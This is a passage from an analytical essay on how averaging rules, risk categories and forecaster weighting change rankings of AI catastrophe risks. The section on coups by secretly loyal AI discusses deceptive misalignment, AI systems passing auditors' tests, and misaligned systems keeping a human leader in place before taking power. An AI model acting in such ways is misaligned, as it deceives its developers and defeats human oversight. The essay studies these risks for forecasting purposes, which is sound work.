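Mixing the answers cuts the arithmetic mean nearly in half. Bates accepted that mixing might also be lowering the headline figure substantially, but thought this tolerable when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. The choice of average matters more than the mixing, since the arithmetic mean is at least six times the geometric pool in both rows of the table.

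The low figure also depends on a few low answers. At one reader's suggestion, Bates removed the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, and the geometric pool of the simulations rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Bates had also replaced answers of 0% and 100% with 1% and 99%, and different replacement values could have changed the result.

Other readers objected to the six-step model. A respondent who has no idea about any of the steps and writes 50% for each will produce a total of 1.6%, so ignorance looks like confidence that the risk is low. The model also leaves out other routes to catastrophe. If AI could cause one by several independent routes, low answers about one route would matter less, and a survey using a model that included them would probably produce much higher figures. Bates agreed that the model's structure deserved a separate analysis.

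Almost all of Bates's respondents put the risk above 1.6% when asked directly. A geometric pool of those direct answers could not have produced a figure below nearly all of them. The low result came from breaking the question into steps and then pooling the products, so 1.6% is hard to read as a summary of what the respondents believed.

Bates's argument for looking at the whole distribution is stronger than the argument for the headline. Suppose a house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year, and its owner learns that houses in the area wired by one careless electrician have a 50% chance while the others have a 1% chance. The owner should find out who wired the house. Bates thinks funders should likewise spend more on learning whether AI is very dangerous or fairly safe. But the survey may not show that the world is divided in this way. One respondent might write 50% because they are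 sure that survival depends on a future coin toss, and another because they think the problem is equally likely to be trivial or hopeless. Only the second believes there is something to find out now, and Bates could not distinguish the two from their answers.

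## How the boundaries between risks and the order of calculation change the ranking

Anyone pooling estimates first has to decide where one risk ends and the next begins, and whether to pool estimates of each catastrophe as a whole or of the steps that would lead to it. Either decision can change which risk ranks first, even if no forecaster changes their mind.

### Three totals from the same forecasts

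Suppose the five forecasters assume that at most one of the three catastrophes (misalignment, misuse or concentration) can happen. Each forecaster's total risk is then the sum of their three estimates, which gives 73%, 35%, 14%, 4.9% and 3.15%. An analyst can either pool these five totals or pool the estimates for each risk and add the results. The linear pool gives 26.0% both ways, because it satisfies marginalisation, but the geometric pool gives two different totals.

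| Calculation with the geometric pool | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Pool each risk separately, then add the results | 9.0% |
| Pool all four outcomes, including "none", and rescale | 11.1% |
| Add up each forecaster's estimates, then pool the totals | 17.3% |

To get the 11.1% total probability of catastrophe, the analyst first takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome, which gives 2.6% for misalignment, 4.1% for misuse, 1.7% for concentration and 67.4% for no catastrophe. These add up to 75.8%, so the analyst divides each by 0.758. Pettigrew and Weisberg point out that, because of this rescaling, the geometric pool is defined only over a specified partition, meaning a list of outcomes of which exactly one must happen.

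Pooling the forecasters' totals gives the highest figure, 17.3%, because a very low estimate for one risk barely lowers a forecaster's total when another estimate is much higher. Forecaster 5 puts misalignment at 0.1% and concentration at 0.05%, but misuse at 3%, so the total stays above 3%. The highest total is 23 times the lowest, while the highest estimate for misalignment is 600 times the lowest. If all five forecasters gave another disaster, such as a natural pandemic, a 12% chance, AI would rank above it at 17.3% but below it at 9.0% or 11.1%.

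### Splitting and merging categories

Suppose an analyst splits misuse into weapons and cyberattacks, and every forecaster thinks the two are equally likely. Misuse as a whole ranked first in the geometric pool at 4.1%, but each half gets 2.1%, so misalignment now ranks first at 3.2%.

Under any rule that gives each risk its own figure, splitting the top-ranked risk moves it out of first place if the pooled figure for its largest part is lower than the runner-up's. In the linear pool, misalignment still ranks first when it is split into three equal parts of 5.5% each. With four parts, each gets 4.1%, and concentration ranks first at 5.3%. Concentration has the highest median, 8%, but splitting it into three equal parts reduces each part's median to 2.7% and puts misuse first at 4%. Splitting can also produce a winner in the majority vote, which had none before because the pairwise results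 formed a cycle. If misuse is split into three equal parts, misalignment beats each of them by 3 to 2 and still beats concentration by 4 to 1.

With equal parts like these, an analyst can undo the effect of the split by adding the parts back together. This doesn't work in the geometric pool when forecasters disagree about which part is dangerous. Suppose two forecasters both put misuse at 10%. One attributes 9.9% to engineered diseases and 0.1% to cyberattacks, and the other does the reverse. The linear pool gives 5% to each part, but the geometric pool gives only 1.0%, so the two parts add up to about 2.1%. If both forecasters put misalignment at 4%, the geometric pool ranks misuse first when it is pooled as a single category, but second when its parts are pooled separately and then added.

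Merging risks can also make the pooling rules agree on which risk ranks first. Misalignment and concentration of power could both end in an irreversible takeover, by AI systems or by people using them, so an analyst might combine them into a single risk. The five estimates for takeover are 68%, 30%, 10%, 0.9% and 0.15%.

| Rule | Takeover | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 21.8% | 4.2% |
| Geometric pool | 6.3% | 4.1% |
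| Median | 10% | 4% |
| Majority vote | 3 votes | 2 votes |

Takeover now ranks first under all four rules, whereas the top risk depended on the rule when there were three risks. This ranking is useful to a funder whose projects, such as better tests for hidden goals in AI systems, would protect against both kinds of takeover. It is less useful to a funder choosing between alignment research and legal limits on a president's control of military robots.

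### Coups by secretly loyal AI

Real categories overlap, as weapons and dangerous capabilities do in the survey by Saeri and colleagues. AI-enabled coups are even harder to classify, because they can involve all three risks in the ranking.

If the head of an AI company stages a coup using AI systems secretly loyal to them, the coup counts as both misuse and concentration of power. It may also count as misalignment, depending on who counts as the systems' makers, since the company head intended the loyalty but most of the engineers did not. Forethought considers company leaders the greatest danger but notes that government officials or foreign adversaries might also plant such loyalties, in which case nobody at the company would have intended them.

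In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, host Daniel Filan argues that secret loyalty is basically the same as deceptive misalignment, where an AI system pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. A company that built a secretly loyal system should therefore worry that the system was deceiving the company too. Even a leader who was 95% sure of the system's loyalty would be taking a 1 in 20 chance of handing power to AI.

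Davidson, who wrote the Forethought report with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, replies that being able to deceive is different from being inclined to. A company could train a system to pass outside auditors' tests while holding back more sophisticated tests that the system has never practised on. Davidson also expects secret loyalties to become feasible before AI systems can scheme on their own, because a large team of AI researchers could work out in advance how to hide a loyalty, while a scheming system would have to do this alone. But Davidson accepts that a company worried about misalignment might hesitate to deploy its systems widely enough for a coup.

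This is a good reason to keep the two dangers apart when designing defences, but it doesn't settle how to count a coup that goes wrong. Forethought considers someone attempting a coup with systems that only appear loyal. The coup might succeed until the systems seize power themselves. A survey would count this as concentration if it classified catastrophes by who started them, and as misalignment if it classified them by who ended up in charge.

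The boundary between misuse of AI and ordinary violence is also unclear. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider a powerful terrorist group that needs only slight help from a weak AI system to threaten humanity. One could reasonably attribute the resulting catastrophe to the terrorists rather than AI. Forecasters who expect AI to play a small part in many attacks could give very different estimates for misuse, depending on how much AI involvement they require for an attack to count.

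Asking about the risks in sequence avoids double counting but favours whichever risk comes first. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to a coup, 10% to a misaligned takeover and 5% to both, so the chance of at least one is 15%. Asked first about a coup and then about a takeover without a coup, the forecaster would answer 10% and 5%. In the reverse order, the takeover would get 10% and the coup 5%. The sequential method would therefore be a bad way to rank the risks, but Cappelen and colleagues use it only to estimate the total chance of survival, which doesn't depend on the order.

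### When one catastrophe prevents another

A coup might also make a misaligned takeover less likely, for instance by ending a race between AI companies. Suppose a forecaster gives a coup a 20% chance, and a misaligned takeover a 24% chance if no coup happens first. If a coup would rule out a later takeover, the overall chance of a misaligned takeover is 0.8 × 24%, or 19.2%. Misalignment then ranks first if survey respondents estimate each risk "barring an earlier catastrophe", but the coup ranks first if they estimate the overall chance of each.

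The same calculation affects how much prevention reduces total risk. Preventing all coups would lower the forecaster's total risk from 39.2% to 24%. This is a drop of 15.2 percentage points instead of 20, because some of the futures saved from a coup would still end in a misaligned takeover.

In an online discussion of the Forethought report, one reader took this reasoning much further. The reader argued that if a human takeover prevented an AI takeover and were a tenth as bad, it might be good news for anyone who put the chance of AI takeover above 10%. This argument assumes that a coup is equally likely whether the future would otherwise have ended in AI takeover or gone well.

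Another participant doubted that assumption, arguing that someone staging a coup would have to trust AI systems with enough power to take over. The coup leader could not rely on people to supervise the systems, since most people would oppose the coup. If the systems then handed power back to the leader, alignment was probably going well and the risk of AI takeover had been low. So coups would mostly replace futures with no takeover at all. The reader was not convinced that obedience during a coup would be strong evidence of alignment, because misaligned systems might keep a human leader in place while it was convenient.

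The participant then asked how to classify a coup leader who believes they are in charge when the AI systems are almost certain to take control eventually. Two forecasters could expect the same events and still give different probabilities for concentration and misalignment, because one is classifying the outcome a month after the coup and the other a decade after. Pooling their answers would treat this difference in definitions as a disagreement about what AI will do.

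### Pooling the steps behind an estimate

Even when everyone agrees on the categories, the ranking can depend on whether the analyst pools people's conclusions or their reasoning. Suppose Ann and Ben each think a misalignment catastrophe will happen only if AI systems become powerful enough to cause one and people then fail to control them.

| | Powerful AI | Loss of control, given powerful AI | Misalignment | Misuse |
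|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 10% | 9% | 15% |
| Ben | 10% | 90% | 9% | 15% |
| Steps pooled first | 50% | 50% | 25% | 15% |

Ann and Ben both rank misuse first. If the analyst pools their conclusions, misuse stays first, with 15% against 9% for misalignment. If the analyst instead pools their estimates for each step and multiplies the results, misalignment gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% and ranks first.

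This happens with both kinds of average, because both pool 90% and 10% to 50%. So every rule is guaranteed to preserve a unanimous ranking only if the analyst pools conclusions.

Courts face a yes-or-no version of the problem. *The doctrinal paradox* (2018) says Kornhauser named it in 1992. Suppose three judges must decide whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant broke it. One judge answers yes to both questions, another only to the first, and another only to the second. Two judges answer yes to each question, so a court that votes on the questions separately finds the defendant liable. But only one judge thinks the defendant is liable, so a court that votes on the verdict finds the defendant not liable.

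The 25% is the average of four probabilities, one for each combination of who is right about each step. If Ann is right about both steps, the probability is 9%, and it is also 9% if Ben is right about both. If Ann is right about powerful AI and Ben about control, it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. If Ben is right about powerful AI and Ann about control, it is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Pooling the steps therefore assumes that who is right about one step is independent of who is right about the other, while pooling the conclusions assumes that the same person is right about both.

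With arithmetic means, there is a simple formula for the difference between the two methods:

mean of the products = product of the means + covariance

The covariance measures whether people who give high answers to one step also give high answers to the other. For Ann and Ben it is 9% − 25%, or −16 percentage points. It is negative because each gives a high answer to one step and a low answer to the other. If the same people are pessimistic at every step, the covariance is positive and pooling the steps gives the lower figure.

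The linear pool averages Ann's and Ben's probabilities for every outcome, which gives 50% for powerful AI and 9% for catastrophe. The implied chance of losing control, given powerful AI, is therefore 9/50, or 18%, and nobody has to average the second column in the table. This is much closer to Ann's 10% than to Ben's 90% because Ann thinks powerful AI is nine times as likely as Ben does, so her estimate of what would follow from it gets more weight.

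The geometric pool is less consistent because its result depends on how the analyst divides up the outcomes without a catastrophe. Both people put the probability of catastrophe at 9%, and if the analyst asks only whether it will happen, the pool also gives 9%. If the analyst instead lists three outcomes (no powerful AI, powerful AI under control, and catastrophe), their geometric means are 30%, 9% and 9%. Rescaling these to add up to 100% raises catastrophe to 9/48, or 18.75%, which is enough to rank misalignment above misuse.

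### Agreement for opposite reasons

In *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, Dietrich and List (2017) defend pooling the estimates for each step before combining the steps. People usually judge a compound event by judging its parts, so it seems reasonable for a group to do the same. The group can also give reasons for its conclusions, because it derives them from its view of each basic event.

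Under conditions similar to those that lead to the linear pool, the group has to use a weighted average for each basic event. But the probabilities of the basic events don't determine how likely they are to happen together. Two events with a 50% chance each could both happen with any probability from 0% to 50%, depending on how they are related. So the group also needs a figure for the correlation, which it can assume or derive from the members' opinions.

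Also, no purely formal test determines which events are basic. If we classify events by their wording, so that "it will rain" is basic and "it will rain or snow" is compound, the answer depends on which words we choose. One forecaster might treat "people lose control of powerful AI" as a single step, and another might divide it into five.

Dietrich and List think agreement about a compound event can be spurious, because people may disagree about its basis. Mongin's *Spurious unanimity and the Pareto principle* (2005) uses the term for agreement that rests on conflicting reasons, and argues that an outside observer has no duty to respect it. Ann and Ben's shared 9% is a clear example, because each thinks the other is badly wrong about how AI will develop.

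Mongin also shows that a group can be wrong to follow a unanimous ranking even when its members reason perfectly. Suppose one ball in ten in an urn is white, and two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back. Each then estimates the chance that the number of white balls drawn is even, meaning zero or two. Someone who drew a white ball answers 10%, because the number is even only if the other person also drew white. If both answer 10%, they agree that an odd number is more likely, but an observer can work out from their answers that both drew white, so the number is certainly even.

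In Savage's standard theory of rational choice, respecting every unanimous ranking of this kind amounts to using the linear pool, so Mongin takes the example as a reason to doubt the linear pool. The example depends on neither person hearing the other's answer, because if they did, each would realise that both balls were white and change their estimate. AI experts have read one another's arguments for years, so unshared evidence is probably a smaller problem for them than conflicting reasons.

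The right answer for Ann and Ben may not be 25%, because it depends on which step each of them knows most about. If Ann builds AI systems and Ben studies how institutions lose control of technology, each may know most about the step they consider likely, and the answer could be close to 81%. If their expertise is the other way round, it could be close to 1%. An analyst who has only their final estimates can't tell which case applies, but one who also has their estimates for each step can at least ask them about their expertise.

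### A worked case with four steps

Cappelen and colleagues provide a more realistic set of steps. They argue that humanity can survive AI in four main ways: the science might prove too difficult, people might ban dangerous research, powerful AI systems might have goals that leave humanity alone, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Catastrophe requires all four to fail, so its probability is the product of four chances of failure, each assuming that the earlier ones have failed.

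Five imaginary people illustrate the method. A strong optimist gives each safeguard a 10% chance of failing, which makes the total risk 0.01%. A pessimist gives each a 90% chance of failing, for a total of 65.6%. The pessimist's estimate is nine times the optimist's for each safeguard but 6,561 times the optimist's for the total risk. The other three totals are 6.25%, 21.6% and 47.9%.

Cappelen and colleagues do not pool these figures, but anyone can do so from their table.

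| Rule | Conclusions pooled | Steps pooled first |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 28.3% | 13.5% |
| Geometric pool | 7.4% | 16.0% |

If all five people put some other risk at 15%, AI ranks first in the linear pool only if the analyst pools conclusions, and first in the geometric pool only if the analyst pools steps.

The linear pool falls because the optimist's estimate is lower than the pessimist's at every step, so the covariance between steps is positive. The geometric pool rises because the lowest estimate in the calculation is now 10% instead of 0.01%.

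The ranking also depends on the number of steps in the calculation. Cappelen and colleagues admit that the line between scientific barriers and bans is blurred, since scientific progress depends on funding and social norms. If an analyst treats the failure of both as a single step, the linear pool of the steps rises from 13.5% to 16.5%. AI then ranks above the other risk again, although the five people's beliefs have not changed.

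### What a survey should fix in advance

Survey designers who want to rank these risks should state whether their categories can overlap and how to classify difficult cases. They could list coups by secretly loyal AI separately, so that analysts can report the ranking with those coups counted under misuse, under concentration and on their own. For coups that later turn into AI takeovers, they should specify the date at which to judge who is in control. They should also state whether each estimate assumes that no other catastrophe happens first.

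The most informative survey would ask every participant for the probability of every combination of risks. Three yes-or-no risks have eight combinations, including the one where none occurs, and a participant's eight probabilities must add up to 100%. This takes more work than three separate questions, but analysts could then merge or split the risks without guessing how much they overlap.

If the survey also asks about steps, the same people should estimate the final probability directly. When someone's step estimates multiply to 2% but their direct answer is 20%, the organisers should show them both figures and ask which they believe. They should also publish each person's complete set of answers, with names removed, because separate averages for each step can't show whether the same people were pessimistic throughout. The organisers should choose the categories, the steps and the main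 calculation before they see any answers, because choosing afterwards would often let them determine which risk ranks first.

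## Weighting forecasters by their track record

The averages described so far give every forecaster the same weight. Track-record weighting instead gives more weight to forecasters who scored better on questions that have already resolved. There are no past AI catastrophes to score forecasters on, so an analyst has to use other questions, and the choice of questions can determine which risk ranks first.

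### From a score to a weight

The Brier and log scores can rank both forecasters and pooling rules. Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. For example, someone who thinks an event has a 20% chance expects a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16 if they report 20%, but 0.17 if they report 10% or 30%.

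Suppose Clara and Dev each forecast ten events, one of which happens. Clara gives every event 20% and Dev gives every event 1%.

| Average score (lower is better) | Clara | Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.100 | 0.098 |
| Log (natural logarithm) | 0.362 | 0.470 |

The events happened 10% of the time, so Clara's forecast of 20% was twice the actual rate and Dev's forecast of 1% was a tenth of it. Dev still has a slightly better Brier score, because Dev was off by nine percentage points and Clara by ten. The log score puts Clara ahead because it heavily penalizes Dev for giving only a 1% chance to the one event that happened.

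One simple method makes each forecaster's weight proportional to one over their Brier score, which gives Clara and Dev almost equal weights. Another makes it proportional to the product of the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. Clara's product is 0.2 × 0.8⁹, or 0.027, and Dev's is 0.01 × 0.99⁹, or 0.009, so Clara gets 75% of the weight. This second method applies Bayes' theorem to the question of whom to trust. With the same reweighting, the linear pool gives the same result whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after their estimates are pooled.

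Weights based on products can quickly become extreme. If the pattern continued for 100 events, Clara's product would be about 48,000 times Dev's. But multiplying is valid only if the events are independent. If one mistaken belief caused all of Dev's errors, the 100 events would be much weaker evidence than they appear.

### Cooke's classical model

Engineers and regulators have used a more elaborate system, Roger Cooke's classical model, for decades. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes and tests it. Experts answer the questions an analyst cares about, along with calibration questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the calibration questions, but the analyst will. Recent studies used between 7 and 17 calibration questions.

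Experts answer with ranges instead of single numbers. They typically name a value they think has a 5% chance of being too high, a middle value, and one with a 95% chance of being too high. The outer two values form a 90% range, which should contain the truth nine times in ten.

The calibration score measures how plausible an expert's results would be if the expert were perfectly calibrated. Missing the true value with two of ten 90% ranges is consistent with good calibration, since a perfectly calibrated expert would miss at least that often about 26% of the time. Such an expert would miss at least seven only about once in 110,000 attempts. The full calculation also checks whether the true values fall above and below the expert's median estimates about equally often.

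An expert could score well on calibration by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The model therefore also scores informativeness, meaning how tightly an expert concentrates their probability compared with a neutral spread over the plausible values, and multiplies the two scores. In practice the product depends mostly on calibration, because calibration scores vary so much between experts. Across 33 studies, the best-calibrated expert on a panel typically had a calibration score 890,000 times as high as the worst.

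Finally, the analyst sets a calibration cutoff. Experts below it get zero weight, and the others get weights proportional to their combined scores. The analyst tries different cutoffs and keeps the one that gives the pooled forecast the best combined score. In 12 of the 33 studies, the best-scoring combination scored the same as the best single expert, which suggests that the cutoff had removed nearly everyone else.

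Cooke objects to adding up Brier scores because someone who gives a coin a 50% chance of heads on every toss gets the same total after 100 heads as after 50 heads and 50 tails. This is true, but it matters less when comparing forecasters, because after 100 heads a rival who had said 90% each time would have a far better total.

### How well performance weights predict

Colson and Cooke found that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies when they used the same questions to set and test the weights, which is an easy test. When they set the weights on 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest, performance weights won in 26 of the 33. If the methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur about once in a thousand tries.

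The advantage came from informativeness, which was about double that of equal weights. Calibration was worse, at about three quarters of the equal-weight value. Performance weighting therefore gave narrower but less reliable ranges. An engineer may find this a good tradeoff, but it is less attractive for estimating AI catastrophe, where misplaced confidence is a large part of the worry.

Earlier tests of performance weights gave mixed results. Clemen found that they won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in one analysis and none in a larger one. These tests removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and predicted the missing answer, a procedure that Cooke considers biased. Suppose one expert gives heads an 80% chance, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts deserve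 equal weights, and the pooled forecast is 50%. But if the tester removes a tail, the expert who expects heads gets four times the weight of the other, and the pooled forecast gives the removed toss only a 32% chance of being a tail.

The evidence base has since grown to 49 studies and 516 experts, according to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019). Almost all of it tests whether experts' performance on some calibration questions predicts their performance on others, because analysts seldom learn the answers to the questions they consulted the experts about. Good performance on calibration questions helps only if the same skill applies to those questions, and the case for weighting forecasts of AI catastrophe this way rests mostly on that assumption.

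### Two records, two winners

Suppose an analyst scores the five forecasters on their predictions of whether unusual political events will happen within a year. Most of these events don't happen, so forecasters 4 and 5, who are sceptical of dramatic change, do best, and forecasters 1 and 2 fall below the cutoff. Another analyst scores the same people on their predictions of how fast AI will improve, and the positions reverse. The table shows the resulting linear pools in percent, with weights in order from forecaster 1 to forecaster 5.

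| Weights | Misalignment | Misuse | Concentration | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 16.5 | 4.2 | 5.3 | Misalignment |
| 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 1.8 | Misuse |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0 | 32.4 | 4.8 | 8.8 | Misalignment |
| 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Concentration |

In the last row, the cutoff leaves only forecaster 3. By choosing the test questions, the analyst can therefore make any of the three risks rank first without changing any estimate or abandoning the arithmetic mean.

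The weights can also matter more than the type of average. With the sceptics' weights, the geometric pool gives 3.6% for misuse and less than 0.4% for each of the other two risks. With the weights that favour forecasters 1 and 2, it gives 24% for misalignment and 4.8% for misuse. Switching between the two averages doesn't change which risk ranks first under either set of weights, although it does when the weights are equal.

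### What superforecasters have a record of

Superforecasters have the best-known track record in forecasting. They emerged from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes the tournament's questions as mostly geopolitical, less than a year ahead, and chosen so that a reasonable answer fell between 10% and 90%.

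Such a record is weak evidence of whether someone can tell 1% from 0.1%. Even if 1% is right, it takes about 210 independent questions, on average, before the results favour it over 0.1% by 20 to 1. The claim that superforecasters outperform specialists also has less evidence behind it than people often suppose. The review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* found surprisingly few studies of the question, and in the best of them forecasters and health professionals did about equally well.

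### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most ambitious attempt to compare superforecasters and experts on catastrophic risk ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 of them about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Hadshar describes four stages in which participants made forecasts, explained their reasons and revised both in teams. The institute rewarded accuracy and explanations that helped others forecast better.

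The table gives the median estimates for AI. Catastrophe meant AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant AI reducing the population below 5,000.

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
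| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Neither question separates misalignment from misuse, so the tournament's forecasts can't be used to rank those two risks. They do show that a ranking can depend on the threshold for harm. Superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 and AI a 2.13% chance, but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

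The groups disagreed more about AI than about any other threat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, likewise found that four months of discussion did not change either side's views much. They suspect that people looked for evidence confirming their views when no outcome was near enough to prove them wrong.

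The experts were an unrepresentative sample of their fields. About 42% of them, and 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which gives high priority to existential risk. One reader of the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. A track record would help if it could show which group to believe.

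### The first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field scored almost the same. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could explain. Superforecasters and these experts both did far better than educated members of the public.

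Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the outcome that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
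| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat each group as one forecaster and multiply the probabilities it gave the four results, the experts' product is about 65 times the superforecasters'. Weighting the groups in that ratio gives a pooled chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 of 11.8%, compared with 7.1% for equal weights. But the four results are hardly independent, since faster general progress in AI would raise all of them. If we count them as a single question of average strength, the ratio falls to about 2.8 and the pooled chance to 9.4%.

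Superforecasters, however, did better than experts on questions about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters' median forecast of $4.50 was closer than the experts' $3.50. Superforecasters were also closer on how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. An analyst who scored only these questions would give superforecasters more weight and get a lower estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe.

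Across all 38 questions, participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk, so weighting them by overall accuracy should leave the average estimate roughly unchanged. Skill may still be relevant to judging catastrophe, because a score based on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, and noise makes a real correlation look weaker.

Pooling affected accuracy more than group membership did. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, a gain more than five times the gap between groups. Individuals failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster who tends to expect no change can therefore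 earn a good record and still miss a rare upheaval.

### Scoring AI forecasts up to 2026

More AI forecasts have resolved since. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what happened, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When leaders said something would happen within six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

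Todd's forecasts were among the more aggressive. He predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics. OpenAI announced an AI solution to such a problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027.

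Some forecasts have also been too aggressive. Todd's median forecast for the leading AI companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which looks too high, since OpenAI and Anthropic had reached about $100 billion by July. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI automating its own development within about two years. Two of its authors checked its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) later raised this to about 75% in light of new data. Todd still considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts.

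Todd's comparison indicates the general direction of people's errors, but it would be a poor basis for weights. Todd selected the forecasts, including Todd's own, and did not score everyone by the same measure on the same questions. Many of the results also depend on whether AI would keep improving at the faster rate that began in 2024 or fall back to the older trend, which was unclear in early 2025. Anyone who predicted the faster rate would look accurate on many benchmarks because of one correct prediction.

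A forecaster's track record on AI also depends on which questions are scored. Participants in an earlier forecasting tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts from 421 people, most of whom worried about AI risk. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, almost exactly the 40.7% that models achieved by the end of 2025. But they forecast $16 billion in revenue for leading AI companies, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion, and overestimated the number of Americans who would name technology as the country's top problem by about a factor of three.

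Epoch AI also checked calibration. People's 80% ranges contained the true value 87% of the time for a software engineering test, but only 58% of the time for revenue. An analyst who used the classical model's cutoff might therefore exclude someone based on revenue questions but keep the same person based on software questions.

### From AI progress to catastrophe

Superforecasters' errors about AI could be a reason to discount their low estimates of catastrophe. AI can't overpower people or help them build a plague until it is capable enough, so someone who expects slow progress has reason to expect less danger this century. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060 and the experts' was 2046, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines*.

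When asked in a survey after the tournament to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, superforecasters raised their median estimate for human extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%. Hadshar also reports that the experts' median rose from 2% to 6% under the same assumption. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it, so different expectations about when AI would arrive explain only a small part of the gap.

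A follow-up study found a similar pattern among 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. But in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with the sceptics at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. The groups also looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would bring their views together, but the best one was expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

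Epoch AI similarly found that respondents who expected AI to surpass humans at every task by 2030 scored no better on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later. People who agree about next year's test scores can still disagree about what they mean. Benchmarks also leave out much of what determines whether a catastrophe happens, such as whether AI systems acquire unwanted goals and whether institutions respond in time.

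The inference is stronger for misuse, where new capabilities more directly increase the danger. In 2025 OpenAI raised its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which Epoch AI's respondents had given a 30% chance. Many forecasters had correctly doubted that AI would invent new kinds of weapon, but had not expected it to give much help to people with only basic training. Someone who foresaw this has shown some understanding of misuse risk, though a change in a company's rating is very different from an attack that kills a million people.

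An analyst can therefore reasonably correct just the part of an estimate that the record tests. If superforecasters were wrong about when AI will arrive, the analyst can use their answer for a world with artificial general intelligence by 2070, which is 1%, instead of giving all the weight to the experts. Averaging the two groups' answers for that world gives 3.5%, compared with 1.1% for their original answers. This correction doesn't assume that people who predicted benchmarks well are also right about catastrophe. It does treat general intelligence by 2070 as certain, so an analyst who was less sure would need a figure between 1.1% and 3.5%.

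### Predicting other people's forecasts

One way to score long-range forecasts before the outcomes are known is intersubjective accuracy, which measures how well a person predicts other people's forecasts. The organisers of the 2022 tournament used a version called reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own probability and predicted what the superforecasters and experts would say. Those who predicted the groups' answers most closely got the best scores. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend such methods to supplement ordinary scoring where outcomes are missing.

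People who scored well gave lower estimates of risk. The table compares everyone's median estimates of AI risk by 2100 with those of the best-scoring fifth of each group.

| Group | Catastrophe, everyone | Catastrophe, top fifth | Extinction, everyone | Extinction, top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 1.82% | 0.38% | 0.088% |
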